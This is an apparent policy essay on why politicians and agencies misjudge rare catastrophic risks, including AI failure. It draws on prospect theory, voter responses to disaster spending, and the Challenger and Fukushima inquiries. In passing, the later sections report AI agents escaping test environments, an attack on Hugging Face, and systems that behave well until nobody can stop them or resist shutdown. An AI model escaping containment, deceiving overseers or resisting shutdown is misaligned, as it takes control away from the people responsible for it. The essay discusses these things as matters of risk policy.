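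The students' offers were also very high. If a statistical life is worth $7 million and the cancer is fatal, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $7. The students offered between 8 and 30 times that. Removing the larger risk is worth $70, and they offered about three times that amount.

People overweight small probabilities even when nothing frightens them. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces each probability with a decision weight that researchers infer from people's choices. In the 1992 version of the theory, the weight of a loss with probability p is:

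w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent from the choices of 25 graduate students. With this formula, a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%, a 1% chance as 4%, and a 0.1% chance as 0.8%. A minister who read that AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and reacted like those students would give that chance too much weight.

The minister would not necessarily overpay for alignment by the same factor, because alignment work is unlikely to remove the whole risk, and people care much more about removing a risk than about shrinking it. In the formula, cutting the risk from 1% to zero is worth 4 points of weight, but cutting it from 4% to 3% is worth only 1.6, even though the private value of alignment is the same in both cases.

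Surveys suggest that people are even less sensitive to the size of a reduction in risk. In one that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. In another, they would pay about the same to insure against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in 10 million. An official could therefore be very afraid of AI failure and still see little difference between a programme that removes a tenth of the risk and one that removes half.

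### When people learn from experience

Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge a risk by their own experience. Suppose each use of an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a serious error, and many officials try it ten times each. About 60% of them would see no errors (0.95¹⁰), 32% would see one and might put the rate at 10%, and about 9% would see two or more. The average of their estimates would be correct, even though most of them would have seen no errors. If the true rate were 1%, about 90% would see none.

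*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning about a risk in an experiment with 100 students in Israel. Half read the odds of each gamble. The others saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and every click showed a sample result. They could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

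One of the gambles resembles a government's choice about safety spending. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds but only 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who learned by clicking usually stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks per problem, and 78% saw the rare result less often than its true probability implied.

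People tend to overweight rare events they read about and underweight those they learn of through experience, a pattern psychologists call the description–experience gap. Later studies have also found the gap, though it is usually smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people who read the odds and people who learned them by sampling outcomes chose the option with the rare event. It was 13.4 points when measured by how many choices matched the predictions of prospect theory.

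The average combines types of choice with very different gaps. When people chose between a gamble and a certain result, the gap was about 20 points, and it was larger for rarer events. When both options were gambles, the gap nearly disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second. Paying people according to their choices did not change the gap.

Small samples were the main cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, they never saw at least one of the possible results. But the gap remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its true odds predict, so they must also treat what they see differently from what they read. Some experiments tried to remove the effect of unlucky samples by making people draw many times, or by giving them samples that matched the true odds. The gaps in those experiments averaged 14.8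 points, but ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

A professional can go a whole career without seeing a rare event. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes a seizure in at least two children in every 10,000. Hertwig and Wulff calculate in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (2021) that, at that rate, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one. A doctor who has given a few hundred injections without a seizure can remember them all correctly and still be wrong to treat them as good evidence about a risk that small.

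### Risks that people round down to zero

People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it so heavily that it costs far less than the expected damage. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists this among the errors that could affect how people think about human extinction. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that residents find it hard to imagine a flood worse than those they remember. Dams can increase the damage because they stop the small floods, so people feel safe and build closer to the river. A large flood then destroys so much that the average yearly loss goes up.

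Demand for insurance also follows recent events. Sunstein reports that the share of people with earthquake cover rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as memories fade. Some people underinsure because they expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats that as a reason for taking too little care that is separate from psychological error. It hardly applies to a government facing an AI catastrophe, because there would be nobody to rescue the government.

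Experiments on insurance also suggest that people will pay little or nothing to cover a risk below a certain probability, because they treat it as zero, but will pay much more than the expected loss to cover a risk above that threshold. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes that people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly overweight them, and that worried people are more likely to think about them. The formula for w(p) is therefore unreliable for the smallest risks. An official who reads an estimate of 0.1% might react as if it were almost 1%, or might dismiss it.

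It can be sensible for one person to treat a small risk as zero. Sunstein gives the example of a one-in-500,000 risk, which most people would do well to ignore. A regulator shouldn't ignore it if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them will be harmed. If the danger is an ordinary one, those 400 victims appear in the statistics and somebody eventually notices. A one-in-500,000 chance of killing all 200 million people at once has the same expected toll, but almost certainly nobody will die, so the statistics won't show the risk.

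### Terrorism, pandemics and North Korean missiles

This evidence supports a rough rule that people give too much weight to threats that are vivid, recent and intentional, and too little to those that are abstract and unprecedented. The legal scholar Wiener (2016) calls the neglect of rare catastrophes "the tragedy of the uncommons", which is also the title of his paper. Societies can learn from repeated experience to stop overfishing or pollution, but they can't learn that way from a disaster that has never happened. Wiener blames what he calls the unavailability heuristic, in which people overlook a danger because no example comes to mind. He also blames "mass numbing", in which people are unmoved by huge numbers of victims, and penalties too weak to deter anyone from causing a catastrophe.

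Terrorism fits the rule well. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked business students who were about to visit Thailand how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Each group saw only one offer. On average, students would pay $17.19 to be covered on the flight home, $13.90 on both flights, and $7.44 on the entire trip. The most specific offer apparently produced the clearest picture of an attack.

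Governments may make similar mistakes. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the United States overreacted to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed only a handful of people, and they consider the Iraq War partly an overreaction to the attacks of September 11. They admit that overreaction is hard to prove in any single case, since a precaution can look wasteful just because the country was lucky. Terrorists also look for weak targets, so precautions may partly explain a low death toll. A stronger criticism is that governments prepare for the wrong attacks. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular places against film-style plots at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

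Pandemics show how much recent experience matters. South Korea mishandled an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome in 2015, when secrecy and poor infection control caused a panic. When Covid-19 arrived, the country responded quickly while most others were still doing very little. Hertwig and Wulff think the earlier outbreak was probably the reason. Governments elsewhere had received many warnings about pandemics but had no such experience.

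But South Koreans also show that the rule needs changing. Between 1984 and March 2020, North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests. These were vivid, recent and intentional, yet most South Koreans paid them little attention. People stop reacting to a warning when it is repeated many times and they come to no harm, even if a hostile government is behind it. South Koreans' calm may be reasonable, because a missile test isn't an attack, but they would be just as calm if the danger were growing.

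Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about unprecedented catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives his argument some support, because the experts it surveyed thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 much more likely than the public did. But that question covered far smaller disasters than Wiener has in mind.

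### Do politicians and officials think like this?

Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect governments to neglect probability for the same reasons as everyone else, and also because frightened voters demand action. In one direct test of politicians, Jona Linde and Barbara Vis gave members of the Dutch parliament a series of gambles. They reported in 2017 that the members departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in the way prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people did.

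A team led by Lior Sheffer compared politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens in 2018. Wording that stressed gains or losses swayed the politicians as much as the citizens, and the politicians were more inclined to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent money on it. The team described the choices to the politicians, so the experiments can't show how politicians react to a danger they know from experience.

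Other professionals make these mistakes too. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than either alone. Yudkowsky draws a lesson that applies to both sides of the AI debate: detail makes an outcome seem more likely, whether the detail is in a story about disaster or a list of safeguards.

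A study that Sunstein cites found that managers rarely ask for probabilities when they face hypothetical risky decisions. Trout reports that the biases behind underinsurance affect firms as well as individuals. Older firms do better if their industry has already had a catastrophe, but AI is a young industry and has not had one.

Prospect theory has the strongest evidence. In 2020, a team led by Kai Ruggeri repeated the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found nearly all the same patterns, though some were weaker. The description–experience gap is also well established, at least for gambles. Wulff and colleagues found slight signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, but correcting for this didn't change their conclusions. The experiments on arsenic and electric shocks provide much weaker evidence because the groups were small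 and the students mostly answered hypothetical questions.

### Reading warnings about AI that mostly works

Officials read about AI failure in reports and letters from scientists. Prospect theory suggests that they would overweight a probability they read there. But many officials also use AI, and in their experience it mostly works. Hertwig and Wulff find that when people have both a warning and their own experience, they often give the experience more weight. Nearly 800,000 people, for example, live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite dire warnings from volcanologists and an offer of money to leave. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most residents have never experienced an eruption.

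Warnings have more effect when they come before people have taken a risk without harm. The Bletchley Declaration came a year after the release of ChatGPT, when many officials had already used a chatbot safely. People also tend to like things more as they become familiar, as the psychologist Robert Bornstein confirmed in a 1989 review of 208 experiments. Familiarity could therefore make officials trust a system for reasons unrelated to its safety.

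That experience provides little evidence about loss of control. A chatbot that drafts letters without trouble for a year has shown that it can do that task, but the most worrying systems would produce the same record, because they would behave well until nobody could stop them.

The laboratory results are a limited guide to decisions about AI. Experimenters know the true odds of the gambles they set, but nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. Hertwig and Wulff acknowledge that research on the description-experience gap cannot be used to predict how people will respond to a danger that has neither a track record nor a reliable description. The gap is also largest when one of the options is safe. A government that believes slower AI development would give a rival the lead sees both options as risky, and the gap was small in experiments where both options were risky.

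*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the bias runs the other way, and that people overestimate small probabilities because of how they write them. Writing an extremely small percentage takes a long row of zeros, which looks absurd, so people choose a number that is far too big. This may well inflate some estimates. But the post also suggests that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰, and nobody knows enough about a new technology to be that certain.

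### Should the incidents of 2026 change this?

Since the attack on Hugging Face and the escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, officials no longer have to imagine an AI system acting against its operators' intentions. These events should raise a government's estimate of the risk that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. If such incidents are three times as likely in a world where that will happen as in one where it won't, a government that had put the risk at 1% should raise it to about 3%. The factor of three is only an illustration, and someone who thinks such incidents were bound to happen in either world should barely change their estimate. The incidents are much stronger evidence about the risk of smaller failures, because they are examples of such failures.

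President Trump's change of tone between September and November roughly matches what the psychology predicts after a vivid event, although he was also under pressure from the industry and Congress. The concern may not last. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who braked and cornered more gently for at least two months after a serious crash, then began taking more risks again in the third. Across 1,300 settlements, caution about major floods faded in the second generation, when people moved back towards the river.

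The incidents could even make officials less worried about the largest failures. Yudkowsky argues that people who regularly experience small disasters assume nothing worse can happen. A government that has seen several AI attacks end without lasting harm may prepare for more attacks of that size. It may also learn too narrow a lesson. After September 11, American regulators banned box-cutters from planes, which did nothing to prepare the country for a different kind of surprise. Stopping agents from breaking out of one type of test environment could be a similar mistake if it uses up the attention officials have for AI safety.

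An accident that killed people would probably have a much bigger effect and could lead to the opposite error. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania leaked radioactive coolant. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the public reaction for a thirty-year halt to new nuclear projects in the United States, though orders had already been falling because of high costs. Utilities instead built coal and oil plants, whose air pollution almost certainly harmed far more people than the accident did.

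## Do elections and short terms in office discourage prevention?

A leader who judged the risk of AI failure correctly could still gain little by reducing it. Voters notice straight away if prevention raises taxes or slows industry. If prevention works, they can't tell whether the government averted a disaster or none was coming. The benefit may also come years later, under a different leader.

AI failure is too new for anyone to measure this effect directly, so most of the evidence comes from floods, storms and earthquakes. Political scientists have compared how voters respond to government spending on preparing for these disasters and on relief for victims afterwards.

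### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used county-level records of federal spending and classed disaster programmes as either relief, such as compensation for farmers' lost crops, or preparedness, such as flood-control works and hurricane planning. They then matched the spending in the three years before each election with the damage from natural disasters and with the vote for the president's party.

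Counties that often flood may vote differently for unrelated reasons, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections and removed each year's national swing. They also controlled for the party's previous result, because counties that had supported the president tended to get more relief.

Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Relief helped the president's party only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for work such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it if it did.

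Federal spending followed a similar pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the focus on relief had grown partly because public criticism after big disasters had concentrated on failures to help victims.

### Is a dollar of preparedness worth $15?

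Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They get there in four steps:

- Spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
- Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction saved $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved $7.37 in one cycle.
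- The protection lasts longer than that, but it wears out by 6% a year, and a 4% interest rate makes later savings worth less. Over four years these rates compound to 26% and 17%. The total saving is 7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

The margin of error in the first step alone means the final figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. Healy and Malhotra also point out that governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so an extra dollar would achieve less than the average one. They apply the 0.105% to damage in the whole country, but only 35% of their county records show any preparedness spending, and a 1% increase adds no money where spending is zero.

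The true figure may therefore be well below $15. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. Even at $4, the government was passing up a very good investment.

### Why didn't voters reward it?

Healy and Malhotra found little support for two explanations of why voters don't reward spending on prevention: that voters have short memories, and that they credit whoever is in office when a project pays off. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as spending over three years. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones.

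That last test isn't conclusive, because a president can finish a levee within one term without a flood occurring to show whether it works. But even after a disaster, the president's party did no better in counties that had received more preparedness money in the previous cycle.

Voters may not have heard about the spending. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, but they did look at Project Impact, a FEMA program from the late 1990s that gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in the participating counties than elsewhere. This only hints that voters reward preparedness when they can see it, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

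Public interest in prevention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

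### What voters say they want

Surveys suggest that people value prevention more than their votes imply. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and disaster relief. The median respondent who had read nothing about the benefits of preparation gave 48% to preparation.

People who had lived through a disaster didn't give more to preparedness than others did, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured exposure by people's own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. A randomly chosen group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group gave preparedness $5.25 million more than the $44.4 million that others gave, a small increase given the size of the claimed savings.

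Cost also had little effect on people's support. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood and varied its construction cost. Cutting the cost from $14 million to $2 million raised average support from about 63 to 68 on a 100-point scale.

Politicians seem to misjudge what voters want from disaster policy. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief.

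*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges Healy and Malhotra most directly. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said the government should put spending on prevention first, while 20% chose relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

They also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention increased the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Real votes provide some evidence for this result. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 referendums on disaster preparedness on general election ballots, and voters approved nine of them. That 82% approval rate compares with 75% for referendums on all subjects that legislatures put on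 those ballots, though 11 is a small number and some of the votes followed a disaster.

These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done, and few voters know that about a real president. The problem therefore seems to come less from voters' preferences than from what voters hear and what politicians believe about voters. But a politician who misjudges what voters want may still be right to expect no votes for preparedness work that gets little attention.

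### When voters have reason to be suspicious

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't require voters to be ignorant or short-sighted. In its mathematical model of elections, only politicians know their own motives. Voters are fully rational and certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but they still re-elect those leaders at very high rates and would punish a leader who spent more.

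Voters who want more prevention can still have good reason to reject a big prevention programme. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of politicians are honest and 20% want to steer public money to their friends. Such a programme suits the dishonest ones because nobody can easily check what it achieved. If 10% of honest politicians and 80% of dishonest ones propose one, two-thirds of the proposers are dishonest. When voters reject these programmes, honest politicians learn not to propose them, which makes the next proposal look even more suspicious.

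Experiments show that people pay attention to a leader's incentives. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), in *Who Do You Trust?*, had people play a game in which they could give money to prevent a disaster. Only the leader knew the true cost, and could exaggerate it. Players trusted the leader less and gave less when the leader could profit from exaggerating.

Gilens and colleagues doubt that this suspicion affects public opinion much. Most of the people in their survey who distrusted the government still wanted it to put prevention first. But the survey asked about prevention in general, and people may be warier of a particular programme with an obvious beneficiary. AI safety is open to this suspicion because much of the information about the danger comes from companies that new rules could help or harm. David Sacks relied on this suspicion when he accused Anthropic's chief executive of "regulatory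 capture".

### How much of the risk falls within one term?

A leader's political horizon is the period over which the leader expects to gain or suffer from a decision. If a disaster has the same probability p every year, the chance that it happens within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares a four-year term with twenty years.

| Risk per year | Within 4 years | Within 20 years | Share of the 20-year risk in the first 4 years |
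|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 22% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 29% |

A president starting a four-year term who cares only about what happens before the next election would ignore about four-fifths of a small risk spread evenly over twenty years. Prevention also takes time to work. If the risk is 1% a year and a safety programme takes three years to have an effect, only about 6% of its benefit over the twenty years falls within the term.

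Short terms alone shouldn't stop a president from funding cheap programmes. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuations, a $10 billion programme is worth its cost if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by one in 65,000. A president who counted only 6% of the benefit would need the programme to cut it by about one in 4,000. Reducing a 1% risk by a tenth would cut it by one in 1,000, four times the amount needed.

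This assumes that the president values lives the way official rules prescribe. A president who cares only about votes would see much less value in the programme, because voters rarely reward prevention even when the government completes it within one term.

### What if AI failure could come soon?

The argument that short terms discourage prevention is weaker if the danger is close. In September, Dario Amodei warned of a takeover of the internet that could happen under the current president, and smaller failures have already happened.

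Most of the risk of the worst AI outcomes by 2050 falls after 2030, according to the median expert's estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If AI progress is rapid, about a fifth of the risk comes before the end of 2030, only slightly more than if the risk were the same every year. If progress is slow, the share is 8%.

Even if an AI catastrophe were only a year away, a president who prevented it would have nothing to show voters except the cost. Fear of blame might be a stronger motive, but voters don't reliably punish leaders for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage in the three years before an election had no clear effect on the vote for the president's party. Hurricane Katrina may have been an exception. Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008 even though the government had sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast. But voters had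 many other reasons to turn against them.

Elections discourage prevention much less in the worst cases, because a leader who expected an AI catastrophe within a year or two would expect to suffer from it personally. Even a selfish leader would then have a strong reason to act, but only if they believed the warning. Short terms in office can also make fast AI development look more attractive, because growth and military advantages may arrive before the next election, while much of the risk comes later.

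### American voters and AI

Polls show widespread concern about AI, so if elections discourage AI safety, voter indifference is unlikely to be the reason. In an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

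President Trump continued to oppose binding rules, so he was not simply following public opinion. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

But the poll is weak evidence that a politician would win votes by paying for alignment. It had no question about what people would give up for safer AI, whereas Gilens and colleagues told people that the governor had raised taxes. "Human control" could also mean many things, and people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers. Few thought either party was better at handling AI, so a worried voter had no obvious party to reward. Data centres featured prominently in major races before the November midterms, but they are a visible local issue, unlike research on whether a model would resist shutdown.

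In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to turn public concern into law by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

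The bill shows that some elected politicians are willing to campaign for prevention, even at a very high cost to industry. But its sponsors risk much less than a president who would have to enforce it and answer for lost growth. A ban is also easy for voters to see and understand. Healy and Malhotra similarly argue that airport security got large investments after September 11 partly because passengers could see it. Elections may therefore favour visible safety measures over a bigger budget for testing models, regardless of which would reduce the risk more.

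In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, advises officials that voters are unlikely to punish them for spending on prevention if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support the project and officials explain what it would prevent. The first condition would be the hardest for an AI programme to meet, because nobody can yet measure how much safety a given budget buys. The unanimous committee vote in June for the US testing centre suggests that both parties could support an AI programme, at least a cheap one.

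### Leaders who face no elections

A leader who doesn't have to win elections can plan further ahead. China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, so Xi Jinping may expect to be in power when a long safety programme produces results. But he also has less to fear from angry voters.

Evidence from natural disasters suggests that this second difference matters. In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012) compared leaders who need broad support to stay in power, as in democracies, with those who need the support of only a few people. Leaders who needed broad support were more likely to face protests and lose office when a disaster killed many people. Those who depended on a small group were also more likely to lose power after a disaster, but the number of deaths made little difference. They therefore had less reason to prevent deaths, and Quiroz Flores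 and Smith think this is why disasters kill many more people under such governments.

*Gimme Shelter*, another comparison of countries, found that natural disasters affected fewer people in more democratic countries, but only where public institutions worked well. Where institutions were weak, more people seemed to suffer in democracies than in authoritarian states.

An earthquake can kill thousands of people and leave an autocrat's power intact, but an AI system that escaped control might threaten the government itself. Chinese officials have recognized this risk, as the state security minister's September essay showed. A ruler who cared little about public deaths could therefore still value alignment highly, especially if he or she expected to remain in power for decades.

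## Why do agencies underestimate the risks of projects they sponsor?

A leader who wants to know how dangerous a project is will usually ask the agency that runs it. The agency knows the project best but also has the most to gain from a reassuring answer. If the agency underestimates the risk, even a leader who plans decades ahead will undervalue protection against it.

An agency may underestimate a project's risks because its data or methods are poor. Errors of this kind should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as forecasters learn. Two other causes consistently make estimates too low. One is optimism bias, sincerely expecting one's own project to go better than the record of similar projects warrants. The other is strategic misrepresentation, knowingly understating a project's costs or risks to get it approved. Outsiders can rarely tell these two apart because they can't see what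 an official believes. The difference matters because better data might correct an optimist's estimate but won't change the estimate of an official who already knows the true figure.

### The space shuttle: one in 100 or one in 100,000?

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets, letting hot gas leak through. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had judged the risk.

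NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle also had two boosters that could fail. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, whereas the shuttle did, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

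Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose estimate of the risk was over 300 times lower than their own. Feynman also made a rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously around 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems the engineers knew about but had not solved.

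### How success became proof of safety

Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight, and officials often took past flights as evidence that the next would be safe. But that record was almost useless for choosing between the two risk estimates, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 per flight. A run of 24 safe flights was nearly certain at the lower risk, but it also had a 79% chance of happening at the higher one. Even at a risk of 1 in 10, the chance would have been 8%.

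Some of those flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings or blown past them, which the design did not allow for. When officials judged whether Challenger was safe to fly, they noted that the erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Engineers use that term for a bridge that could carry three times its expected load without damage. Feynman argued that if a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed.

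NASA's formula for predicting the erosion made the problem look better understood than it was. Analysts had fitted it to past measurements without understanding what happened inside the joint, and some of those measurements were twice what the formula predicted.

NASA also relaxed its rules for certifying the main engines. The changes did not cause the accident, since the engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but they show that the habit had spread beyond the boosters. NASA started with a civil aviation rule that let an engine run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. Engineers then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. A lower limit would have been awkward because one of Challenger's engines was due to come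 very close to 1,375 seconds on its last flight.

Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, but he doubted that anyone knew this well enough to rely on it.

He put much of the blame on the launch schedule. Engineers could not meet the original criteria in time, so officials changed the criteria, often with arguments that sounded logical.

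The team that wrote the shuttle's flight software worked for the same agency and did much better. A separate group tested the code as a suspicious customer would. Everyone treated errors found at that stage as very serious, and the testers had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests as unnecessary so late in the programme, again treating past success as proof of safety.

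Feynman offered two possible reasons for the managers' figure without choosing between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, which would be strategic misrepresentation. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued for sincere belief in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage one step at a time while following NASA's own procedures.

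NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two vehicles, Challenger and Columbia, or about one every 68 missions. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's own analysts estimated that the risk had been around 1 in 10 on the early flights and had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the last ones. Even the engineers had therefore underestimated the risk of the early flights by a factor of about ten, and the managers had underestimated it by a factor of about 10,000.

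### Fukushima

In Japan, one ministry both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, which concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was "profoundly manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

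The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause a total loss of electricity. TEPCO didn't protect the plant against this, and the regulator didn't require it to.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body outside the ministry, did no better. It told nuclear plant operators that they need not consider a long loss of all power, because the probability was small and other safeguards existed. It then asked the operators to write a report explaining why they didn't need to consider it. Deciding that a danger is negligible and then asking the industry for the reasons is closer to misrepresentation than to optimism. According to the parliamentary inquiry, TEPCO feared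 that new safety rules would interrupt its reactors' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits.

The plant's good record was also weak evidence that it was safe. Its first reactor had started up 40 years earlier, and a wave that comes on average once in a thousand years would not occur in 96% of 40-year periods.

Both inquiries had the benefit of hindsight. Investigators who know how a disaster happened can find the memo that predicted it, but an agency may have received hundreds of other warnings that came to nothing. Governments also hold such inquiries only after something goes wrong, so Challenger and Fukushima can't show how often agencies underestimate risk.

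### What cost overruns add

Researchers have much better records of project costs, including those of projects that went well. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates decision-makers had when they approved them. After inflation, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. About nine in ten projects went over budget. New railways also carried about half as many passengers as planners had forecast.

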